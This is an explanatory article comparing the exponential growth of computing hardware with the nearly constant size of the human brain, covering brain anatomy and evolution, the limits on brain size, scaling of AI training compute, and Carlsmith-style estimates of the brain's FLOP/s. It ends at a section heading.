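# The growth of computing hardware, the fixed size of the human brain, and the limits on how far computers can scale

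## The question and the units it is asked in

Comparing computing hardware with the human brain is one of the oldest ways of forecasting when machines might match or exceed human intelligence. The size of the human brain stays nearly the same from one century to the next, while the amount of computing that people can build or buy has grown exponentially for decades. If that growth continues for long enough, machines will overtake the brain in computing, however large the brain's lead was at the start. It is harder to say whether the growth can last that long and how much a lead in computing would matter.

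Written out as premises, the argument is short:

1. What a thinking system can do depends partly on how much computation it performs.
2. The size of a brain and its energy supply put a bound on the brain's computation.
3. People can enlarge computers, build more of them and improve their parts.
4. So computers will overtake brains, unless some limit stops them first.

"Overtake" can mean that computers will come to perform more operations than a brain does, or that they will think better than people. Premises 2 and 3 alone imply only the first. The second also requires premise 1, which is qualified by the word "partly".

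### Where the argument comes from

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, came to the question in the early 1970s, when his stereoscopic vision programs ran far too slowly on the mainframe he was using. Most of the field saw no shortage of computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were sufficient and only a few theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec (1976) replied with an analogy to flight in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He argued that designing a good aeroplane around a feeble engine is heartbreaking work, but "with enough power anything will fly", and that engineers learn aerodynamics best once they have some bad aeroplanes to experiment with. Two decades later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated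 the computing power of the whole brain by scaling up from the retina, and forecast cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that lists ten advantages machines could have over people. One is the number of computational elements. Skull volume and metabolism limit how many neurons an animal can have, and cooling, development time and signal delays may limit the number further. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its owners can add remote capacity by cable. Kaj Sotala likewise says that a digital mind could move to more powerful hardware, whereas people cannot drastically upgrade their brains.

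Bostrom's list also answers the objection that humanity can add brains by having children. New brains arrive slowly, and each starts out helpless and without its parents' knowledge, whereas a finished program can be copied onto any free hardware. The same passage gives a reason to be careful with premise 1. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees', which suggests that size matters, but they are only a fifth the size of sperm whales', so the number of elements cannot be the only factor.

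### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends signals. Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* describes the process. Signals from other neurons reach the cell's dendrites, which are fine branches, and change the electric charge inside the cell. If the change passes a threshold, an electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, runs down a longer fibre called the axon. The axon meets the next neuron at a small junction called the synapse. The spike makes the synapse release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which change the charge in the receiving neuron, and that neuron may then fire too.

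Repeated use can also strengthen or weaken synapses for a long time, and this is a large part of how a brain learns. So synapses both pass on signals and hold much of the brain's memory, whereas in a computer the processor and memory are usually separate.

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and it is the natural thing to count when estimating how much a brain computes. Because an axon branches, one spike produces many synaptic events. For example, a hypothetical neuron with 1,000 outgoing synapses that fires twice a second produces 2,000 synaptic events a second. Converting this count into an amount of computation requires deciding how much arithmetic one event is equivalent to.

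### Operations and precision

The usual unit on the machine side is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers. "Floating-point" refers to how the computer writes the numbers, which is much like scientific notation, with a string of digits and an exponent that places the point. A FLOP count gives an amount of work, as kilometres give a distance. FLOP/s, the number of operations done per second, gives a speed. People describe a chip in FLOP/s and the training of an AI model in FLOP. (Moravec's papers use an older unit, MIPS, for millions of instructions per second. An instruction and a floating-point operation are different things, so the two units have no exact exchange rate.)

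Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) a computer uses to represent each number. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, and 32 bits about 4.3 billion. Using fewer bits makes numbers less exact but speeds up arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. By that rule, a chip that handles every format from 32 bits down to 4 is about eight times faster at 4 bits than at 32, and a FLOP/s figure quoted without its precision could refer to either speed. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, also doesn't specify a precision. It requires only that a floating-point number have a fixed one, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one.

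A brain-equivalent is an assumed number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do what one human brain does, given the right software. This number need not be the minimum, as *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) explains with an analogy to bridges. If the only bridge you know is built of bricks, counting them tells you how many are enough for a bridge, though a better design might need far fewer. If the bridge is steel, there is no clear way to say how many bricks are "equivalent" to it until somebody specifies what the brick bridge must do. The brain is like the steel bridge, so any brain-equivalent figure depends on an assumption about what must be matched.

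### Growth against a constant

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is the time it takes to double. An invented example shows what happens when such a quantity chases a fixed one. Let *B* be the computing speed that some task requires, and let the machines of today supply a thousandth of *B*. If their speed doubles every two years, then after *t* years they supply

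*B* × 2^(*t*/2) / 1,000.

This equals *B* when 2^(*t*/2) = 1,000, which takes about ten doublings, or 20 years. For most of that time the machines seem far from reaching *B*, and four years before they reach it they still supply only a quarter of it. Twenty years after reaching *B*, they supply about a thousand times as much.

If the estimate of *B* was too low by a factor of ten, the crossing needs about 3.3 more doublings and comes less than seven years late. Errors in the doubling time matter more, since at four years per doubling the original wait becomes 40 years. But if growth stops after eight doublings, the machines stay at about a quarter of *B* and never cross. A poor estimate of the brain therefore only delays the crossing while growth continues, but it can determine whether the crossing happens at all if growth ends near that point.

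### Four quantities that grow separately

"Computing power is growing exponentially" can refer to at least four things. People run them together all the time.

| Quantity | Usual unit | What raises it | Where its limits lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip | FLOP/s | More or faster transistors, lower precision | Transistor size, heat, the supply of data to the processor |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per dollar | Speed rising faster than price | Cost of factories, chips and memory |
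| Energy efficiency | FLOP per joule | Less energy spent on switching and on moving data | Circuit design and, in the end, thermodynamics |
| Computing stock | Total FLOP/s of all AI chips in existence | More spending and production, better chips | Money, factories, memory, electricity |

A joule is a unit of energy and a watt is one joule per second, so operations per joule and operations per second per watt are the same number.

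If a new chip is three times as fast as its predecessor, costs twice as much and draws three times the power, price-performance rises by half and energy efficiency stays the same. The effect on the computing stock depends on how many chips factories make. If they can make only a third as many of the new chip as of the old one, they add the same capacity each year as before. The stock still grows, because the older chips keep working.

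According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, computing per dollar rose steeply for about three decades from 1960, while the computing available to a single AI program hardly changed. Researchers had used ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but by the late 1980s they were working on ten-thousand-dollar workstations, and the move to cheaper machines offset the gain in computing per dollar. In the exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the largest machine that any researcher can get. He pointed out that if the median is what counts, one could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everybody else. Anyone who extrapolates a hardware trend to a date for machine intelligence has to answer this question, because a trend in computing per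 dollar gives a date only when combined with a budget.

Measuring the computing stock requires a unit that covers many different chips. The research group Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent in *AI Chip Sales*, its database of estimated shipments. The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This unit reflects only peak speed, while performance in real work also depends on how fast memory can feed the processor and how fast chips can exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of capacity that includes both factors grew at a different rate from the same chips' 8-bit arithmetic.

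### Why matching hardware is not a matching mind

A computer fast enough to do what a brain does is of little use without a program that does it. Moravec knew this, and Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) treated the brain's processing power, the arrival of equal hardware and the creation of the software as separate questions. McCarthy's old position has therefore persisted to some extent, but programmers now mostly get the software by training it. A computer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model does well on a large body of examples. In Carlsmith's account, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would have known how to write by hand.

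This gives premise 1 some support. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power law in the computation used for training, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same proportion, provided that model size and data grow suitably. The evidence from exam scores is more mixed. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released up to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. It accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model from the earliest period they studied, and 88% for the best model from the latest period. Those two high figures each describe a single model, but they fit the general pattern that the leading developers use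 the most compute.

Technique matters a great deal among models below the top. Mertens and colleagues found that, even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile turned compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Technique can matter near the top too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists algorithms and data alongside compute as the inputs to progress.

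Hardware and software are not fully independent, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the model. Some better methods help only on big machines, which is close to what Moravec expected of aeroplanes.

Training a language model also takes far more computation than running it. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and running it takes about 2 FLOP per token for every active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on language-model design, follows an accounting in which training takes about 6. The forward pass still takes 2, and the other 4 go to working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change. Most of the difference in total computation comes from the number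 of tokens used in training rather than from this factor of three.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports that its V4-Pro model uses 49 billion parameters for each token and that its main training run covered more than 32 trillion tokens. Running the model for one token therefore takes about 10^11 FLOP (2 × 49 billion), and the training run took at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion). With the same amount of computation, the model could write 96 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. These estimates leave out some computation, including later training, but including it would not change the overall comparison.

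A computer able to run a program as capable as a brain could therefore exist years before anyone can afford to train such a program. But anyone who has trained a model owns or has rented enough machines to run many copies of it, which supports premise 3. If DeepSeek's training had taken 100 days, the same rate of arithmetic would be enough to run about 1.1 million copies at ten tokens a second each. In 1998, Moravec predicted that big computers at the factory would do the learning and that copies of the result would go out to robots with modest processors.

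Running a model once takes little computing, but the total for a billion users is large. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving its products and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

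## Anatomical studies: what holds the human brain at its size

A human brain weighs about 1.3 kilograms and has a volume of a little over 1.2 litres. Anthropologists usually measure the space inside the skull, called the cranial capacity, because the skull survives long after the brain decays. They fill the skull with millet seed and pour the seed into a measuring vessel, or they calculate the volume from the skull's dimensions. The brain takes up about 92% of this space. *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) pools published measurements of almost 9,000 people and finds an average capacity of 1,345 cubic centimetres (cm³). The standard deviation is around 145 cm³, so about one person in three differs from the average by more than that.

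### Neurons, synapses and watts

The brain's neurons are hard to count. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reports that published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, then settled at a round 100 billion with no clear source. In 2009, a group that included the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel replaced that figure with a measurement.

Neurons lie much closer together in some parts of the brain than in others, so a count from one slice is a poor guide to the whole. The group's method, described in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025), removes this unevenness by turning the brain into a well-mixed liquid. The researchers grind the tissue in detergent until the cells fall apart, leaving their nuclei floating in the liquid. They stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, stir, count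 the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope and multiply up to the full volume. They then use an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of most neurons to find what share of the cells were neurons.

The 2009 study applied this to the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 and found 86 billion neurons on average. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval that Goriely calculates for the average is wide, from 73 to 99 billion. The only other such count that Goriely found, from Roberto Lent's group, covered five women aged 71 to 84 and averaged 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women were older and had lighter brains, but nobody has shown that either fact explains the gap, which could also come from a systematic error in one of the laboratories. The often-quoted 86 billion is therefore better read as a range of 61 to 99 billion. That range is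 narrow enough for a comparison with computers, in which other quantities are uncertain by factors of ten.

About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles perception, language and planning. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which helps coordinate movement. The number of cortical neurons also varies a lot between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three cortical counts and reports variation of 100% or more in each.

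Synapse totals are rougher, because researchers get them by multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. Carlsmith, whose brick bridge appeared earlier, works with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. With 86 billion neurons, that is between about 1,200 and 12,000 incoming synapses each. Even the multiplication has a trap in it. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product, since every synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise count twice. That is right if the average includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, and wrong if it includes only one kind. (How many FLOP/s all this tissue is worth is a separate and much more uncertain estimate.)

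Most accounts put the brain's power at about 20 watts, though Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, gives 15. Both figures are consistent with the brain using 20 to 25% of the body's energy, the range given by Luppi, Rosas and colleagues (2022) in *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution*. A body that burns 2,000 kilocalories a day runs at 97 watts, and a fifth of that is 19 watts. At complete rest, a body might burn 1,600 kilocalories a day, or 77 watts, and a fifth of that is 15 watts. A fifth of the body's energy is a large share for an organ that makes up 2% of its mass. Other primates spend 8 to 10% of their energy on the brain, and most other mammals spend 3 to 5%.

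### Two million years of growth

*Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* finds from 193 fossils that the skulls of human ancestors held around 500 cm³ until about two million years ago, only slightly more than those of living great apes. Then the brains of the genus *Homo* began to grow. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils and fitted a line to the natural logarithm of their cranial capacity. The line rises by 0.416 per million years, which means the growth was exponential, as in computing, but with a doubling time of 1.7 million years (ln 2 divided by 0.416).

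Gingerich counts 25 years to a generation, or 40,000 generations in a million years, so the same line gives an average growth of 0.416 / 40,000, or about 0.001%, per generation. Brain volume on the fitted line rises from roughly 615 cm³ two million years ago to 1,412 cm³ today. Over 80,000 generations, that averages 0.01 cm³ each, less than the volume of a grain of rice.

The actual pace varied. Gingerich finds two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million years ago to the end of the last ice age, with a long standstill between them. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied 285 skulls, allowing for body size and ancestry. They found that brains grew over time within each species, and faster in later species, rather than jumping in size when a new species appeared.

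Brains could have changed much faster than they did. By extrapolating his data down to a single generation, Gingerich infers a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations per generation, or about 20 cm³ for a brain of modern size. Some of that must be error in measuring and dating the fossils, but it matches the median rate in present-day field studies. Almost all of these changes cancelled each other out. A shortage of variation therefore poorly explains why brains grew so slowly, and it makes sense to look for disadvantages of larger brains that limited their growth.

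### What a bigger brain costs

Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, warn against confusing the constraints on brain size with the causes of its growth. An ancestor who could feed a larger brain still needed some reason to have one. They also point out that virtually all studies in this field rest on correlations. Both cautions apply to the six constraints that recur in these studies.

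**Energy.** Neurons use a lot of energy, and raw food yields few calories for the time it takes to find and chew. According to the "expensive tissue" hypothesis, which Luppi and colleagues review, apes must therefore trade brain size against body size. Human ancestors overcame this limit by eating richer foods and later by cooking, which gave them more energy in less time and let them manage with a smaller gut. Dunbar and Shultz add that foraging for longer leaves an animal less time for everything else and exposes it to more predators.

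Energy was probably a serious constraint for most of the two million years, but it no longer seems to be one. Doubling the brain's 20 watts would take about 410 extra kilocalories a day. Hofman thinks the heart and blood vessels could evolve to supply a bigger brain, and cites a calculation by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995) that neither metabolism nor heat is likely to limit the human brain until it is at least ten times its present size.

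**Cooling.** Blood carries away the brain's 15 watts of heat, which would be a problem if it had to escape through the well-insulated skull. A larger brain would need faster blood flow or cooler blood, and there is room for that because blood vessels fill only about 4% of the brain's volume.

**Wiring.** If every unit in a network has its own line to every other unit, *U* units need *U*(*U* − 1) lines. Ten units need 90 and a hundred need 9,900. No brain could support full connectivity, so neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, and a small number of fibres carry long-distance signals. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, which is enough to put any two modules about two steps apart.

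Even with these savings, wiring takes up a larger share of the brain as brains get bigger. The long fibres make up the white matter, while the grey matter contains the cell bodies and their local connections. White matter fills 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans. Saving on fibres also has a drawback. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes a study of 29 people in which those with the most direct and fastest links between brain areas had the best working memory. The study is small, but it fits the general picture that the benefits of long fibres justify the space they take up.

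Signals take longer to cross a larger brain, and nerve signals are far slower than signals in chips. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but according to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40%. By that rule, halving the delay takes an axon four times as wide, which fills sixteen times the volume and pushes everything else further apart. The fatty insulation called myelin speeds signals up with less extra energy and space, and large brains use a lot of it. Still, a signal takes more than a hundred times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

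**Noise.** One way around the last two problems would be to make everything smaller, but ion channels limit how thin axons can be. These protein valves open and close to produce nerve impulses, and heat alone can open one by accident. A thick axon has so many channels that a single error makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, where one stray channel can set off an impulse. The thinnest axons in the brain are close to this limit and probably fire about six false impulses a second. Slightly thinner ones would fire more than a hundred. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but take more energy to open.

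**Birth.** The traditional explanation is that the pelvis limits the size of the human brain. Walking upright favours narrow hips, but a large head needs a wide birth canal, so mothers give birth early, when much of the brain's growth is still to come. A rival hypothesis is that the mother's metabolism sets the limit. On this view, birth comes when the fetus starts to need more energy than the mother can supply, and the pelvis has evolved to fit the baby. This is plausible because the brain uses so much energy, 65% of a newborn's total according to Scientific American.

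Both hypotheses predict helpless newborns, so the age of that helplessness doesn't show which is right. *Human newborns have been helpless for 1 million years* (Baisas, 2026) dates it to a time when the average capacity on Gingerich's line was about 930 cm³. Adult brains have grown by half since then, so if the pelvis or the mother's metabolism was already forcing babies to be born early, that didn't prevent the growth. Hofman likewise doubts that birth limits adult brain size, because a brain could become larger without any radical change in its growth before and around birth.

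### How large could a human-type brain become?

Having set aside energy, cooling and birth, Hofman looks for the limit in wiring and delay. His model starts from measured brains of monkeys, apes and humans. Across these species the volume of cortical grey matter grows almost in proportion to the brain, as the 0.985 power of brain volume *V*, while white matter grows as the 1.241 power. Whatever is left over is the volume *S* available to the cerebellum, the brainstem and all other parts outside the cortex:

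*S* = *V* − *aV*^0.985 − *bV*^1.241,

where *a* and *b* are constants that fit the measurements. In a small brain *S* rises with *V*. But the last term has an exponent above one, so it eventually grows faster than the brain does and eats into everything else. *S* peaks at 366 cm³ when the brain reaches about 3,500 cm³, and falls to zero at about 8,750 cm³, where the brain would be nothing but cortex and its wiring. Hofman takes the peak as the point of maximum processing capacity. Beyond it, he argues, the brain would have more cortical neurons but less ability to integrate what they do.

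Two other calculations in Hofman's review give similar sizes. In one, the openings through which fibres pass between the cortex's folds and the white matter beneath have their greatest total area in a brain of 2,800 cm³. The other is again from Cochrane and colleagues, who modelled processing per unit of time and found the best size to be about twice the present one. They estimated that the human brain's processing is only 20 to 30% below the optimum. If that is right, doubling the brain's size would improve processing by at most 43%.

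These numbers deserve some scepticism. Hofman's peak lies at about two and a half times the size of the largest brain in the data, and the formula describes only volumes, so it is an assumption that ability falls as *S* shrinks. Primates have also escaped a limit of this sort before. In rodents, neurons get bigger and sparser as brains grow. Scientific American reports that a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to hold 100 billion neurons, while a human brain holds about that many in 1.4 kilograms because primate neurons stay small. A limit based on rodents alone would therefore have ruled out the human brain. Hofman concedes that new structures could evolve and claims only that the existing plan has no easy path of improvement left. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns.

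Who is right hardly matters for the comparison with computers, because growing to 3,500 cm³ would be only 1.4 doublings for the human brain and would take 2.3 million years at the average rate of growth in the fossil record.

### Has the brain stayed the same size?

The human brain grew for two million years, and some anthropologists think it has recently been shrinking. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, collected 987 skulls, from an ape almost ten million years old to people of the last century, and looked for dates at which the trend in size changed. They found a decline that began about 3,000 years ago. They proposed that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others, which made a large brain, with its high energy needs, less necessary.

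Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, criticized the sample. Only 23 of the 987 skulls came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, which took up farming at different times. More than half of the 987 came from the last hundred years. When they averaged the modern human skulls within each century, so that the recent ones no longer outweighed the rest, the change 3,000 years ago disappeared. They concluded that human brain size had been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

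*Human brains have shrunk*, a reply from the other side, argues that averaging by century gives one odd skull as much weight as hundreds from a better-sampled century, and can hide a real trend. The reply adds skulls from the disputed period, drops a questionable collection, and compares the ends of the series directly. The 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls older than 11,700 years average 1,458 cm³. The drop after 3,000 years ago is 117 or 159 cm³, depending on the modern average used. Nineteen earlier studies had also reported a decline, of 8.5% on average.

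Villmoare and Grabowski's criticisms weaken the date of 3,000 years much more than the simple comparison of ice-age skulls with modern ones. The nineteen studies also provide some evidence of shrinkage, although they share biases and some of their data. Anthropologist John Hawks points out in Live Science's *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?* that collections of skulls contain too many men of European ancestry, which makes a worldwide trend hard to establish. Brains in at least some populations probably shrank by about a tenth, but when and why is still unsettled. In the same article, however, Villmoare sees no evidence of any meaningful change.

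More recently, the space inside the skull has grown. DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants*, measured brain scans of 3,226 people from a long-running health study in Massachusetts. After adjustment for age and sex, the space averaged 1,234 millilitres in people born in the 1930s and 1,321 in those born in the 1970s, an increase of about 7%. Most of the increase remained after the researchers allowed for people also having become taller. The measurements cover only the space above the cerebellum, so they are not comparable with whole cranial capacities.

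Evolution can't have caused this growth in four decades. DeCarli and colleagues suggest better conditions early in life, and Hawks attributes most of a similar rebound over the past 150 years in industrialising countries to nutrition. One weakness of the study is that the people born in the 1930s were about 70 when scanned, while those born in the 1970s were about 46. A narrower comparison of people aged 55 to 65 still found a 1.7% difference between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1950s. It isn't clear that the extra space holds more neurons, though. Cortical grey matter grew by only 2.2% over the whole period, a trend too weak to distinguish from chance. The overall gains also shrank, from 30 millilitres in the first decade to 17 in the last.

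So human brain size has changed by perhaps a tenth in ten thousand years, and part of that change was a recovery. Growth in computing hardware is measured in doublings, and a change of a tenth is about a seventh of one doubling.

### Does size matter for ability?

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig et al., 2015) pooled 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores. Volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared). A person whose brain is about 145 cm³ (one standard deviation) larger than average would on average score 3.6 IQ points higher. Part of the correlation could come from factors that affect both brain volume and test scores, such as childhood nutrition.

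Volume may be a poor guide to how many neurons a brain contains. In Lent's five brains, the one with the most neurons was the second lightest and the one with the fewest was the second heaviest. Five brains are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a larger brain can have fewer neurons. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls the evidence for a link between neuron count and ability equivocal, because studies of guppies bred for larger brains support one, studies of laboratory mice don't, and the effect in humans is moderate and differs between the sexes.

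Brain mass is also a poor guide to intelligence across species. A cow's brain is over a hundred times the size of a mouse's, but cows are not noticeably cleverer than mice. The table compares the human brain with those of three other large mammals. The elephant figures come from an earlier count by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, and the human figures come from the four men in the 2009 study, whose brains were heavier than average.

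| Species | Brain mass (kg) | Neurons in whole brain (billions) | Neurons in cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 | 86 | 16 |
| Gorilla | 0.5 | 33 | about 8 |
| Minke whale | 2.7 | 57 | 3.2 |
| African elephant | 4.6 | 257 | 5.6 |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, so the total number of neurons does not seem to determine cognitive ability. Almost all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, as are the whale's. Herculano-Houzel proposes that the number of cortical neurons best predicts ability. By that measure, humans rank first, great apes second, and whales and elephants level with baboons and macaws.

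This neat result depends on a disputed count. Earlier researchers, who sampled slices under the microscope, had put the minke whale's cortex at 12.8 billion neurons and the pilot whale's at over 37 billion, more than twice the human figure. If those figures are right, either pilot whales are more intelligent than people or the number of cortical neurons is the wrong measure of intelligence. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues argue that the older studies sampled too little tissue. They counted a whole hemisphere, but from only one animal, and the team includes Herculano-Houzel, whose hypothesis was at stake. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives whales and elephants 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons and humans 12 to 16 billion, so humans still have more, but by a much smaller margin.

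Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist quoted in Scientific American, finds that intelligence correlates best with the number of cortical neurons combined with the speed of their signals, which falls as the neurons spread out. This supports a limited form of the premise that thinking depends on computation. More neurons help when they are in the cortex and close enough to work together, but other added bulk seems to do little.

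### More brains

The comparison with computers treats the size of a single brain as fixed, but humanity has never had to rely on just one brain. The world's population has doubled three times in a little over two centuries, from about a billion in 1800 to more than eight billion today. Writing lets people use the thoughts of others who are far away or dead, and institutions such as universities and firms let them divide up problems too large for one person.

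The archaeological record suggests that this has mattered more than brain size for a long time. Dunbar and Shultz note that toolmaking went unchanged for very long periods and doesn't correlate well with the growth of the skull. They accept that cultural transmission helps explain why human achievements exceed those of other primates by many orders of magnitude. They are more cautious about the claim that larger populations innovate faster, because all the evidence for it comes from societies since the beginning of farming. But in that same period people went from early farming to making microchips, with brains that were no larger than before, and possibly smaller.

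A computer that equals one brain is therefore far from equalling humanity. If brains simply add up, its capacity would have to double 33 times to match eight billion of them.

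## Estimates of how much computing the brain does

The fullest attempt at an estimate is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform.

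Joseph Carlsmith considered four methods of estimating how much computing the brain does. One counts what neurons and synapses do, and another scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. A third starts from the brain's energy supply, and a fourth from the rate at which it moves information. The results run from about 10^12 to 10^21 FLOP/s, with better evidence for the lower half of that range.

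### Counting synaptic events

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each one receives per second. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so the main remaining uncertainty is the firing rate, and many early estimates used one that was too high. Bostrom's 1998 paper, for example, assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at every synapse and five bits per signal, which comes to roughly 10^17 operations per second.

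Neurons can fire 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body does. His estimate for the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in part of a cat's visual cortex hardly fire at all.

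Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. At one spike per second, Bostrom's figure would fall to 2.5 × 10^15.

The next step is to decide how much arithmetic to count for each event. The simplest answer is one FLOP, because a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent that with a single addition. One study found that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and a neuron's voltage has a useful resolution of 6 or 7 bits, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough.

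A more detailed model would also include how the current through each synapse rises and fades. Sarpeshkar (2010) estimates 40 FLOP for that and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, so the total ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but simulations usually recalculate the state of every neuron at every time-step, often a thousand times a second or more, whether or not a spike has arrived. These frequent updates roughly offset the smaller number of neurons. The table shows how much computing several neuron models would need for a brain of 10^11 neurons.

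| Model of one neuron | Arithmetic | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 20 million FLOP every millisecond | 2 × 10^21 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic description of the nerve impulse, based on the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. The Izhikevich model reproduces much of the same behaviour with two equations. Carlsmith thinks many computational neuroscientists would consider even Hodgkin–Huxley more detailed than necessary for matching the brain's abilities, so he again sets his upper estimate at 10^17.

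An estimate must also account for learning and the brain's other kinds of signal. Nobody knows what rules the brain learns by, and Carlsmith counts this among the largest uncertainties in the method. Some evidence suggests that learning requires only a modest amount of computing. The standard way of training artificial networks takes only two or three times as much arithmetic as running them on the same data. Some physical changes in the brain are also slow. Over two weeks, adult mice replaced only 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit.

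Most of the other signals are slow or imprecise. Neuropeptides, for example, drift between cells and affect whole groups of them, and one nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, so they would at most double the total if each took as much computing to model as a neuron. The case for leaving out electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell, is weaker. A simulation might have to update them every millisecond, in which case they would add little computing only if they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor.

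### One neuron as a deep network

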